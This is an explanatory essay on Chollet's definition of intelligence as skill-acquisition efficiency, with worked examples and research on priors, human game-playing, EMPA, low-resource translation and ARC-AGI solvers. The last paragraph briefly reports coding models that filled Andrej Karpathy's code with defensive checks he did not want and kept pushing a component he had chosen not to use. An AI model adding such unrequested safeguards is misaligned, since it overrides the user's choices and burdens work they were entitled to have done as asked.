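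Someone also has to choose two numbers for each task. The sufficient skill threshold, θ, is the score at which a skill program counts as having solved the task. The task value, ω, is how much success on that task matters compared with success on others.

### Generalization difficulty, priors and experience

H(*s*) stands for the algorithmic complexity of *s*, and H(*s* | *r*) for the length of the shortest program that produces *s* when it receives *r* as input. If *r* already contains most of *s*, the second length is small. Let Sol be the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold in evaluation, and TrainSol the shortest one that performs perfectly on the training situations. Then

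generalization difficulty = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol).

If Sol is 1,000 bits long and turning TrainSol into Sol takes 450 bits of instructions, the generalization difficulty is 0.45. If TrainSol already reaches the threshold in evaluation, the generalization difficulty is zero.

The formula for this ratio gives the fraction of the solution that the training solution leaves unexplained. Chollet's paper mistakenly describes it as the fraction "explained", but he evidently meant what the formula gives, because he also writes that a task has zero generalization difficulty when the best training solution works in evaluation.

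The shortest rule that fits the training examples can still fail on new ones. Chollet illustrates this with three labelled points on a line. To use simple numbers, suppose the point −5 has the label "no" and the points 2 and 7 have the label "yes". The rule "yes if the number is above zero" is very short and fits all three. A second program gives any new point the label of its nearest neighbour, and it is longer because it has to store the three points. Both programs label the training points correctly, but they disagree about −1. The short rule labels it "no" because it is below zero, while the second program labels it "yes" because it is closer to 2 than to −5. If the correct label is "yes", fixing the short rule means putting back information that the rule leaves out about where the examples lie.

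Generalization difficulty is compatible with Chollet's remark to Patel that the shortest program that fits the training data tends to generalize best. Such a program will probably work when later situations resemble the training situations, and generalization difficulty measures how far it falls short in the later ones.

The formula for priors compares the length of the solution with what remains to specify once the system's initial state is available:

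priors = (H(Sol) − H(Sol | initial system)) / H(Sol).

Priors are 0 for a system that starts with nothing relevant and close to 1 for a system that starts with the solution. Chollet uses the initial state a second time, to make generalization difficulty developer-aware:

developer-aware generalization difficulty = H(Sol | TrainSol, initial system) / H(Sol).

This figure is near zero for a system whose engineers have written the solution into it, as Deep Blue's builders did for much of chess, even if the training examples reveal little of it.

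Experience accumulates step by step. At each step it is the amount by which new data shorten the remaining description of the solution:

experience at one step = H(Sol | system) − H(Sol | system, new data).

Total experience is the sum of these amounts over the curriculum, divided by H(Sol). Data that are irrelevant or repeat what the system already knows add nothing. If the system fails to retain useful information, however, the same data count again the next time they appear.

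### The intelligence formula

The final formula combines these quantities:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ (probability of curriculum × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)) ].

The formula uses developer-aware generalization difficulty. It sums only over the curricula that bring the system up to the skill threshold, so a system that reaches the threshold half the time scores roughly half as high as one that always does. A second version of the formula replaces the threshold with the highest skill the system can reach.

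An example with invented numbers shows how the terms interact. Two systems reach the same threshold on the same task with the same skill program, the shortest possible one, which is 1,000 bits long. The first system starts with more relevant knowledge, so given its initial state, only 200 more bits are needed to specify the program, compared with 900 for the second. Each system acquires its missing bits during training. Given both the initial state and the training solution, 50 bits of the program remain unspecified for the first system and 400 for the second. A third system is like the second but has to go through the same material three times before it retains any of it.

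| | Well-stocked | Bare | Forgetful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Developer-aware generalization difficulty | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Difficulty / (priors + experience) | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

All three have equal skill, so an ordinary benchmark would rank them equally. By Chollet's measure, the bare system scores eight times as high as the well-stocked one.

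Priors and experience add up to 1 for the first two systems because a system cannot, except by luck, end up with information that it neither started with nor took in. A system that finishes with exactly this program must therefore get all 1,000 bits from those two sources, though one that reaches the threshold with a different program may need less information about this one. The bare system scores higher because more of the solution lay beyond its initial state and the simplest training rule, not because it used less information in total. Its other 400 bits came from details of the training examples that the simplest rule would have discarded, such as the positions of the three points.

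The formula also doesn't reward fitting the training data alone. A system that always returned the shortest program that fits its training data would score zero, because it would succeed only on tasks with zero generalization difficulty.

### Program lengths that nobody can calculate

In *On a measure of intelligence*, the logician Yuri Gurevich (2024) likes the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency but finds Chollet's mathematical formalization unconvincing. He points out that Chollet proves no theorems with it. He also argues that the numbers depend too heavily on the programming language used to measure program length.

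Changing the language changes algorithmic complexity by at most a fixed amount, but it can greatly change generalization difficulty. Generalization difficulty is a ratio, and adding the same amount to the top and bottom of a ratio can change its value. In Gurevich's example, the two lengths are 1 and 100, so the generalization difficulty is 1/100. In a language where every length is greater by a million, they become 1,000,001 and 1,000,100, and the ratio is almost 1.

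The same problem affects comparisons between systems. Suppose the language in the worked example required every program to begin with the same 1,000-bit header. With no change to the systems themselves, the well-stocked system would score 1.05, the bare one 1.40 and the forgetful one 0.50. The bare system's score would be only a third higher than the well-stocked system's, instead of eight times as high, and the forgetful system would drop from second place to last.

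A language with a pointless header is contrived, and one can insist on a sensible language that has little built in. Gurevich accepts this as a reply, at least in principle. It works best for long solutions, where a difference of a few hundred bits hardly matters. That difference matters much more for short solutions, such as the rules of small puzzles.

His other objection, that algorithmic complexity is uncomputable, applies to every language. No computable estimate is guaranteed to stay within any fixed distance of the true value. A researcher who finds a 400-bit program knows that the shortest one has at most 400 bits, but generally can't show that no shorter one exists. Generalization difficulty is one such length divided by another, so an estimate of it can be too high or too low.

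#### Measures that can be calculated

Other researchers have replaced these lengths with quantities they can calculate. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) uses a single programming language, in which a program is a set of ready-made blocks joined by wires. One example program opens a browser tab, searches for a video and plays it. The language leaves few ways to write the same program, so software can score a system's answer by comparing its structure with a reference program, without running it. The same comparison measures generalization difficulty as the distance between a task and its nearest neighbours in the training curriculum. However, a correct program with an unusual structure can score lower, and loops and recursion, which ordinary programs use often, are hard to express in the language.

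*Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) estimates how much inductive bias a task requires, meaning the information a designer must build into a system, beyond the training data, for it to generalize. The estimate uses the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary, the precision the task demands and the acceptable error rate. A follow-up, *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024), calculates the amount within a family of models the researcher chooses. The amount is smaller, for example, if the family contains only convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. The result still depends on this choice, much as program length depends on the programming language, but other researchers can see the choice and repeat the calculation with a different one.

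The full formula still can't be used on a modern language model. The model's initial state includes all its pre-trained weights, so almost all of its pre-training data counts as priors. Nobody can say how many bits of a given solution those weights already contain.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Chollet's definition was not the first to use algorithmic complexity. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent takes actions, and the environment returns observations and rewards, which can never add up to more than 1. Their formula is

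Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in it, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment of this kind that a computer can simulate. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 100-bit description has a weight of about 10^−30.

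Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it only plays chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation, because that program can exploit some regularity in almost any environment.

Chollet would also rate Deep Blue low, but because of the knowledge its engineers put into it. Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for priors. It does favour fast learners, because an agent loses rewards while it learns, but an agent that knew what to do from the start would score higher still. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that when distant rewards count for little, an agent can come close to the highest possible score, that of the theoretical agent AIXI, with a stored table of what AIXI would do in the first steps. The formula therefore can't separate learned skill from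 recalled patterns.

The choice of programming language, or reference machine, is a problem here too. Legg and Hutter conceded that it could change the ranking of agents but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent ones. Leike and Hutter proved that the effect can be arbitrarily large. For example, a machine can give almost all the weight to a single environment in which AIXI's preferred first action means it never receives another reward, while any other first action earns the full reward. AIXI then scores close to zero. On another such machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. These machines are plainly unnatural, but Leike and Hutter knew of no satisfactory definition of a natural one.

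Even with a reasonable machine, simple environments dominate the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet performance on the simpler ones almost completely determines the result. The measure is also uncomputable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls it "only a theoretical definition", unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Chollet's definition is equally uncomputable, but it has the advantage of including priors and experience.

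### Human tasks as the frame of reference

Legg and Hutter call their measure "in no way anthropocentric". They wonder whether humans would do much better on it than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialized for human senses. Chollet's measure is deliberately anthropocentric, averaging over tasks that are meant to matter to people.

One of his reasons is the No Free Lunch theorem, a result from the 1990s. If every possible problem counts equally, no learning algorithm does better on average than any other, because better performance on some problems is offset by worse performance on others. General intelligence therefore has to be general over some range of tasks. Legg and Hutter avoid the theorem by giving simple environments more weight, but that is also a choice of range, and expressing it mathematically doesn't make it more neutral.

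People are specialists too. Chollet's example is the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a set of points. People do this well by eye when the points are on paper, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point. The two problems are mathematically very similar, but humans evolved with a need to find short paths, not long ones. A test over all possible tasks would therefore miss what we mean when we call someone intelligent. It would also include many tasks whose results nobody could interpret or use.

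Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that a definition relying on the human example lacks the universality needed to compare humans and machines. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts speed of adaptation as the measure but proposes including useful tasks that no human can do. This seems a reasonable extension, and Chollet's formula allows it, because the average can include any task and give it any value. But the extension loses the comparison with people, because they can't provide a baseline for tasks beyond them.

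The freedom to choose tasks and values is also a weakness. A laboratory that gives mathematical proofs a higher value than visual puzzles will get a different ranking from one with the opposite preference, and the formula provides no way to decide which is right. Choosing a definition of general intelligence raises the same problem. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current systems already have artificial general intelligence because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on performance but not under the skill-acquisition definition. More test results wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because the definitions measure different things.

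Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, raised a related doubt when Gurevich asked him about Chollet's work. He granted that Chollet has a model but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to, since no model matches everything people mean by intelligence. One answer is that some learners pick up unfamiliar tasks from less information than others do. That claim is narrower than a theory of intelligence, but it can be tested by checking whether a system that scores well on one set of new tasks also learns other new tasks quickly.

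### Computing cost and the shape of learning

Chollet's main formula does not account for the computation a system uses. He separately lists efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions. He focused on information efficiency because he thought it the most useful for AI research at the time. Legg and Hutter exclude resources on principle, arguing that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller.

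The example of the rat is a good argument against dividing intelligence by brain size, but ignoring computation has odd results. A system could, in theory, try every possible 1,000-bit program on the training examples and apply a good rule for choosing among those that fit. It might need few priors and few examples, and the formula would not lower its score for testing about 10^301 programs. In a less extreme case, the two Gemini 3 models that solved the same grid puzzle used very different amounts of reasoning, which the formula also ignores.

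A single score also doesn't show how learning progressed. Chen describes two students, one who learns quickly up to 90% and then slows down, and another who starts slowly but is faster after that point. The first is more efficient if the threshold is 90%, but the second may be if it is 99%. Chollet's formula deals with this only by requiring someone to choose a threshold. Publishing the whole learning curve would be more informative, though sometimes there would be no overall winner.

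Chen also objects that children learn better than adults in many studies, so the definition implies that human intelligence declines with age. Correcting for priors would probably widen the gap between children and adults, since children start with less relevant knowledge. The objection is a good reason to doubt that efficiency is all people mean by intelligence, but a much weaker reason to avoid using efficiency to compare machines.

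### Using the definition to design tests

Gurevich does not think the approach depends on its mathematical foundation, and a test designer can follow it without calculating program lengths. The simplest way is to compare systems that have similar priors and receive the same examples, so that neither priors nor experience has to be measured. The system that reaches the higher skill on new tasks is then the more efficient learner. This works well in a competition where everyone trains a small network from random weights, but badly for comparing a person with a language model, because no one can give them the same starting knowledge.

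To compare how efficiently humans and machines learn new skills, a designer can choose tasks that require little knowledge beyond what both already have. Chollet designed his benchmark to assume only core knowledge, the few assumptions about objects, agents, number and space that humans probably hold from birth. Because he states these assumptions, critics can identify tasks that require other knowledge.

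Accounting for generalization difficulty requires tasks that a system's developers have not seen. The tasks should also differ enough that a rule solving the published ones will not solve the hidden ones. To control for experience, the test designer can fix the number of examples or count how many a system uses.

*ARC-AGI-3* measures action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs to complete an unfamiliar game, and uses it as a stand-in for data, time, computation and risk. Chollet and colleagues expected this measure to allow the first formal comparison of learning efficiency between humans and AI, seven years after the original formula. Counting moves is a sensible way to estimate experience, because each move yields new information about the game, but a poor way to estimate computation, since a model can reason for a minute or an hour before making the same move. The count doesn't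 measure priors at all, so a model trained by its developers on thousands of similar games would also finish in fewer moves.

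## Why prior knowledge speeds the learning of new tasks

A model that has practised on thousands of similar games needs fewer moves in a new one because it has less left to find out. Learning can be treated as a choice among hypotheses, in which the learner starts with a set of rules that might be true and each example eliminates some of them. Prior knowledge removes most of these rules, or makes them less probable, before the first example arrives.

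### Ten buttons and a lamp

Suppose a box has ten buttons, and each button either lights a lamp or does nothing. There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to wire the box. If all of them are equally likely, each press halves the number of wirings that still fit, so a learner needs ten presses to find the right one.

Now suppose the buttons come in three colours, and the learner knows that buttons of the same colour behave alike. Only 2^3 = 8 wirings remain, so three presses, one for each colour, are enough. In general, when each example halves the number of remaining candidates, the number of examples needed is the base-2 logarithm of the initial number of candidates. Knowing the colour rule saves seven presses out of ten, so this learner starts with roughly 0.7 of the solution under Chollet's formula for priors.

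The prior speeds learning only if it is true. If two red buttons behave differently, the correct wiring is not among the eight that the learner considers. The learner presses one button of each colour, settles on a wiring, and is wrong about at least one button. Further presses can expose the mistake but can't correct it, because the learner has already ruled out every wiring that would fit.

A more cautious learner keeps all 1,024 wirings and gives the eight a combined probability of 99%. A single surprising press then makes it reconsider the others. But it may stop testing before it makes that press, because it is 99% sure of its answer after trying one button of each colour.

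### What the No Free Lunch theorem adds

The colour prior also lets the learner predict seven buttons it has never pressed. Without the prior, it has no basis for predicting the tenth button even after pressing the other nine, because two wirings remain possible and they differ only on that button. This is a small example of the No Free Lunch theorem.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the no-free-lunch theorem with an example in which someone predicts each morning for three days whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Since the oatmeal is either tasty or not each day, there are eight possible histories. Whatever method the person uses, it makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. This holds both for a method that expects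 the past to continue and for one that expects the opposite.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the frequent conclusion that all learning methods are equally justified, because giving every history the same weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They accept, however, that any procedure that draws conclusions from data alone must favour some conclusions over others that fit the data equally well. In many standard methods, the user supplies this bias separately, as a set of candidate rules, and the method does as well as it can within that set. "Press until one wiring is left" is one such method, and it works equally well with 1,024 wirings or with eight.

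Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the no free lunch theorem is a weak constraint in practice because nearly all of the problems it averages over are noise. At most one in 512 bit strings can be shortened by ten bits or more, whereas real datasets usually compress well. Learners that favour simple patterns can therefore do well in many fields. Goldblum's team arranged tables of flight delays and advertising clicks as images and gave them to networks designed for photographs, and the networks still generalized. Untrained language models with random weights also assigned higher probability to simpler number sequences. This bias towards simplicity helps explain why one type of network can learn so many things. It is a very general prior, though, and does not include specific knowledge, such as that a locked door needs a key.

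### Core knowledge

People start with specific assumptions about the world. In *Core knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) propose that human thinking rests partly on four systems, which represent objects, actions, number and space, and suggest there may be a fifth for social partners. Chollet lists the assumptions built into such systems. Objects hold together as they move, do not appear from nowhere or vanish, and affect one another only by contact. Agents have goals and pursue them efficiently. Small numbers of things can be compared and added, and places have distances, directions, insides and outsides. A child who already assumes that objects don't vanish doesn't need to test whether a ball that has rolled behind a chair still exists.

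Kinzler and Spelke (2007), in *Core systems in human cognition*, draw their evidence from studies of infants, adult non-human primates, and children and adults in different cultures. Infants can't answer questions, so experimenters time how long they look. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* describes the usual procedure: an infant watches one scene until it loses interest, and the experimenter then shows a scene that differs in one respect. Longer looking suggests that the infant noticed the change. One use of this method is to test whether infants react when one solid object seems to occupy the same space as another. Infants only a few hours old prefer to look at groups of objects whose number matches the number of sounds in a series, according to *A cross-cultural investigation of people's intuitive beliefs about the origins of cognition*.

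Researchers still dispute whether such knowledge is innate. *Is Empiricism Innate?* outlines both positions. Nativists point to abilities in very young infants and in people who had no opportunity to learn them. Empiricists reply that a powerful learning mechanism could acquire the same knowledge soon after birth. Infants only a few hours old have had little time to learn this way, but many other findings come from infants who are months old and have seen a great deal. The dispute matters less for test design, because a test of older children or adults can assume this knowledge if nearly everyone has it by then, wherever it came from.

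### Knowledge or learning strategy?

Chollet divides human priors into three groups. Low-level priors, such as an infant's grasping reflex, are too specific to matter for his purposes. Knowledge priors concern the outside world and include core knowledge. Meta-learning priors govern how people learn, and include the expectation that information has a modular structure, with larger patterns made of smaller ones. He argues that a fair test should control for knowledge priors, because a system that starts with more knowledge has an advantage unrelated to its intelligence. It should not control for learning strategies, because in his view "they *are* intelligence", which is what the test is meant to measure.

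He concedes in a footnote that the boundary between knowledge and learning method is subjective. The brain's built-in ability to navigate in two dimensions, for example, could be called either knowledge about space or a specialized method for learning about places. The box of buttons is ambiguous in the same way. "Buttons of one colour behave alike" is knowledge and "try one of each colour first" is a strategy, but nobody would adopt the strategy without the knowledge. The quick learner gets less credit for its three presses, and so looks less intelligent, if an evaluator classifies the colour rule as knowledge rather than strategy.

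### Removing priors from a video game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much prior knowledge helps people learn a game. Forty people played a small game in which a robot climbs past enemies and fire to reach a princess. They finished in just under a minute, using about 3,000 key presses. The researchers then replaced the pictures with meaningless textures and left the game otherwise unchanged. Another forty people needed two minutes and 6,500 key presses. A program that learned by trial and error, with a bonus for curiosity, took about 4 million actions in either version.

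The main experiment used a larger game, in which the player has to fetch a key and carry it to a door. Its several versions had the same layout, and most differed only in appearance. Each version had 120 new players, who knew the controls but not the goal.

| Version | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognizable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
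| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues masked | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of the 120 players did. Players had evidently used the pictures to work out the order of the goals as well as to recognize the dangers.

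Dubey and colleagues conclude that general priors matter more than specific ones. The most important in their ranking is the assumption that distinct objects are worth exploring, followed by the assumption that things that look alike behave alike. Specific facts, such as what a key is for, rank lower. This ranking is plausible, but the experiment does not firmly establish it, because the total playing times support it better than the differences between versions do. The plain blocks added 2.5 minutes to a 1.8-minute game, and adding the decoys to that 4.3-minute version took another 3.4 minutes. The decoys therefore added more minutes but increased the playing time by a smaller multiple.

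The last version was so unpleasant that many players gave up, and the researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25. Twenty minutes therefore probably understates how hard it was. Players who finished it moved almost at random, and many said they could only memorize the way through.

To check whether the altered versions were simply harder to see, the team ran their learning program on similar changes to the small game. Hiding the meanings, the objects or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the program, but giving every platform a different look nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. The researchers attribute this to the program's convolutional network, which is designed to treat similar patches of an image similarly and so acts as a prior in a program that was supposed to have none.

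### Building priors into a player

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) did the reverse in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, giving a program assumptions like a person's. Their program, EMPA, assumes that a game contains classes of objects, that rules determine what happens when two objects touch, and that certain conditions end the game in a win or a loss. It compares possible descriptions of the game, favours those that best predict what it has observed, and uses the most probable one to plan. To learn more, it brings together kinds of objects it has not yet observed in contact.

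Ten classes of objects allow more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible descriptions. By the same calculation as for the button box, about 125 perfectly informative yes-or-no answers would identify one of them. A few hundred well-chosen actions could provide that much information, while random key presses mostly reveal only what the player already knows.

The researchers tested EMPA on 90 simple games and compared it with 300 people. They measured learning efficiency by multiplying the share of levels a player completed by the number of levels completed per step. On 79 games, EMPA was between one-tenth and ten times as efficient as people. DDQN, a standard deep-learning program that starts without EMPA's prior knowledge, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game where the player must find a key while avoiding monsters,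 people and EMPA could complete all the levels within 500 steps. DDQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and never reached the fifth.

EMPA received a list of objects and their positions, so it didn't have to interpret a picture, and it expressed its hypotheses in a subset of a language designed for writing games of this kind. Its starting assumptions therefore suited these games unusually well. The comparison with DDQN measures how much good priors help, and Tsividis and colleagues say they never meant DDQN as a serious rival.

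Knowledge of objects was not enough by itself. A version of EMPA that kept this knowledge but explored mostly at random, instead of deliberately, failed badly on games that require a long series of steps before any reward. This seems to support Chollet's separation of knowledge from strategy, although EMPA's strategy depended on its knowledge. The strategy was to seek contact between unfamiliar classes of objects, which requires the concept of a class of objects, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from knowledge and how much from strategy.

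### Learning a language from a grammar book

Language models get their priors from text. In their 2024 interview, Patel gave Chollet the example of Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no written material. When Google put a grammar book and a dictionary in Gemini 1.5's prompt, the model could translate into the language. Patel said he couldn't learn to form Spanish sentences from a dictionary, and argued that training on so much text had made the model a faster learner. Chollet replied that the model had probably reused a suitable template from its training data.

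The two accounts are more similar than they sound, because both describe a prior. A model that has processed hundreds of languages begins with a short list of ways a language might work, much as the learner with the coloured buttons begins with eight possible wirings. The two men disagree about whether using such a prior counts as learning something new.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of the book helped a model translate. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the book's example sentences and its explanations separately, and scored the translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a reference translation. From English into Kalamang, the model scored 11.0 with no help, 22.6 with only the explanations, 33.7 with only the examples and their word-by-word glosses, and 34.4 with the whole book. In the other direction,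 adding the explanations to the examples lowered the score slightly. A prompt with only a small selection of the example sentences, less than a hundredth as long as the book, scored 38.9.

Aycock and colleagues conclude that the model translated by using examples and made no effective use of the grammar. That is a little too strong, because the explanations alone doubled the score. Some of that gain, however, may have come from the Kalamang words quoted in the explanations.

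Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, avoided several of these uncertainties by inventing the languages. A program generated two vocabularies and a set of paired grammar rules. One pair might put the verb before its object in the first language and after it in the second. No model could have seen these languages before, and the researchers could check every translation exactly. With small grammars and short sentences, OpenAI's GPT-5 translated almost perfectly, so a model can apply written rules without a collection of example translations. Accuracy dropped sharply as the grammars approached the several thousand rules that a human language would need.

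The experiment also shows which habits from training interfere with learning a new task. Fewer than 1% of the world's languages put the object first and the subject last, yet GPT-5 translated into this order as well as into common ones. The writing system affected accuracy much more. Accuracy was highest in Latin script, lower in Cyrillic, lower still in Hebrew, and very low in Hebrew with vowel marks. When the models made mistakes, they typically chose the wrong word from the vocabulary, invented one, or left one untranslated.

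#### Teaching the strategy separately

If knowledge and strategy are distinct, it should be possible to teach one without the other. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*. They trained small language models to translate rare languages. Every prompt included dictionary entries, example sentences and, where available, grammar passages. One copy of a model learned by supervised fine-tuning on correct translations. Another learned by reinforcement learning, earning a higher reward the more its translation overlapped with the correct one. They tested both copies on varieties of Romansh, a Swiss language, and on five languages unrelated to any in the training.

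| Model (Qwen3-4B), with reference material in the prompt | Romansh varieties in training | Other Romansh varieties | Five unrelated languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

Fine-tuning worked better than reinforcement learning for Romansh, including varieties that the model had not been trained on. On the unrelated languages, fine-tuning halved the original model's score, while reinforcement learning raised that score by about half, to 0.27, which still indicates poor translation. Šnajdr and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught a "meta-skill" of using reference material, whereas fine-tuning fitted the model to particular languages. The reward used the same measure of overlap as the test, which may have favoured the reinforcement learning model,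 but that can't be the whole explanation, since the same model scored lower on Romansh.

These results give Chollet's distinction some support, because the two kinds of training had opposite effects on new languages. But the distinction still isn't sharp. The strategy is already in the weights before the model is given a new language, and Chollet's formula counts anything there that shortens the solution. A procedure for looking up words shortens a translation program just as a list of words does. The procedure applies more widely, though, because a good way of using a dictionary helps with any language that has one, while vocabulary from one variety of Romansh helps with other varieties.

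### Small puzzle solvers

Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles assume only core knowledge, so researchers can use them to compare networks that must learn this knowledge from the puzzles with a program whose designers wrote it in.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the developer mvakde trained a small network from random weights for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% in the harder ARC-AGI-2. When the network trained on each puzzle separately, as CompressARC does, its ARC-AGI-1 score fell to 20%, so experience of other puzzles helped considerably. When mvakde instead replaced the three coordinates that mark each grid cell's position with a single running count, the score fell to 24%. A simple built-in assumption about space thus added 20 percentage points, even though mvakde regards designing such biases into a model as bad practice.

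A model trained from scratch can still need a great deal of experience. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that the full training of one very small solver took about 750,000 steps of 768 examples each, or 576 million presentations, so many examples must have been repeated. Much of the useful learning can also happen late, during test-time training. According to *arc tiny transformer models*, a network with 50 million weights solved 9% of the ARC-AGI-1 public puzzles before test-time training and 47.75% with it, though choosing among 128 candidate answers and being allowed a second guess also raised the second figure.

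Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a 2026 program that has no neural network and searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples. It changes and selects candidate programs in a process modelled on evolution, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers based on core knowledge. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, almost double mvakde's figure, using 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle.

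This is what we would expect from the button box example, since good priors leave less to search. However, the priors came from people who knew the benchmark, so by the developer-aware standard some of the credit for the score belongs to Case and Danger. Their second program, AlexNot-ODE, applies the approach to scientific data and recovers known differential equations from a few noisy measurements, which suggests that the search method is useful beyond grids. They also combined AlexNot with a leading neural solver, and the combination did better than either alone. This implies that the written-in knowledge covered puzzles the neural solver had not learned to solve in training.

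### Why people learn quickly

In the small robot game, people needed 3,000 key presses, while the learning program needed 4 million actions. Researchers attribute gaps like this to people's evolved priors, their years of experience and schooling, or a better method of learning.

Patel raised the first possibility when he pointed out that our ancestors had a very long time to adapt to physical space. Chollet replies that people are born knowing very little about the world, because evolution can pass on only information that affects survival and stays the same over long periods. Yet he also calls innate priors the source of our ability to learn efficiently. These two views are compatible, because a small prior can save a learner a lot of work. For example, the rule that buttons of one colour behave alike can be stated in a short sentence, but it rules out 1,016 of the 1,024 wirings.

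Patel also suggested that people are not as quick as they look, because by adulthood they have had about 18 years of training. This is convincing for school subjects, which most people learn slowly, but it fits early childhood less well. Spelke notes in *Precis of What Babies Know* that by the age of six, children have learned their native language and a commonsense understanding of places, objects and people, with very little explicit teaching. They have still had years of experience watching, listening and handling things, however.

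Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in a November 2025 interview that evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but that people also reliably learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He took this as a sign that people have a better method of learning than machines do. The argument has a gap, because people can use old priors to learn a new subject. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* treats core knowledge as a starting point for academic learning, and a sense of number and space obviously helps with mathematics. An adult who takes up programming also has decades of experience in following instructions and finding mistakes.

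In the game experiments, people needed about 1,300 times fewer actions than the learning program when the pictures were meaningful, and still about 600 times fewer when they were not. The cues in the pictures therefore explain only about a factor of two. The rest could come from other priors, such as the effect of gravity and the use of arrow keys, or from a better learning method. When Dubey's team masked all the visual cues in the larger game, people lost most of their speed, but that game was too hard for the learning program to provide a comparison. EMPA, a program with suitable assumptions, can match people without any unknown human method, but it also learns by a different method from DDQN, so its success does not isolate the effect of knowledge. Priors probably explain a large part of the human advantage in games like these, but for language and mathematics the evidence does not rule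 out any of the three explanations.

Machines also learn faster when they know more. Patel asked why larger language models need fewer examples, and Chollet said they have more reusable building blocks for representing a new pattern. He added this helps only when the new pattern resembles what they have already learned.

### When priors mislead

A wrong prior can slow learning more than having no prior. In Dubey's experiment, players took 4.3 minutes to finish the game when plain blocks stood for the objects and 6.1 minutes when the pictures were misleading. Players who saw the misleading pictures had to unlearn what the pictures suggested as well as find out what each object did.

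A prior can do harm even when the learner sees nothing that contradicts it. The same team made a very simple game with a robot, a princess and rewards in hidden places. All 30 people who played it assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Like the cautious learner who is 99% sure after three presses, the players could have changed their minds if something had surprised them, but they stopped before anything did.

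Language models make comparable mistakes. They have given base-ten answers to base-nine sums, and GPT-4o replaced a nonsense word with an English one. Šnajdr's fine-tuned model is a more severe case. With a dictionary and example sentences for Kachin in its prompt, it scored 0.01 after fine-tuning on other languages, down from 0.18 before.

Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, reported the same problem in everyday programming when Patel interviewed him in October 2025. He had been writing nanochat, a compact program for training a chat model, and had written his own routine for sharing results between processors instead of using the standard component. The coding models he tried kept misinterpreting the routine and suggesting the standard component. They also filled the code with defensive checks he did not want. He found them useful for more conventional code.

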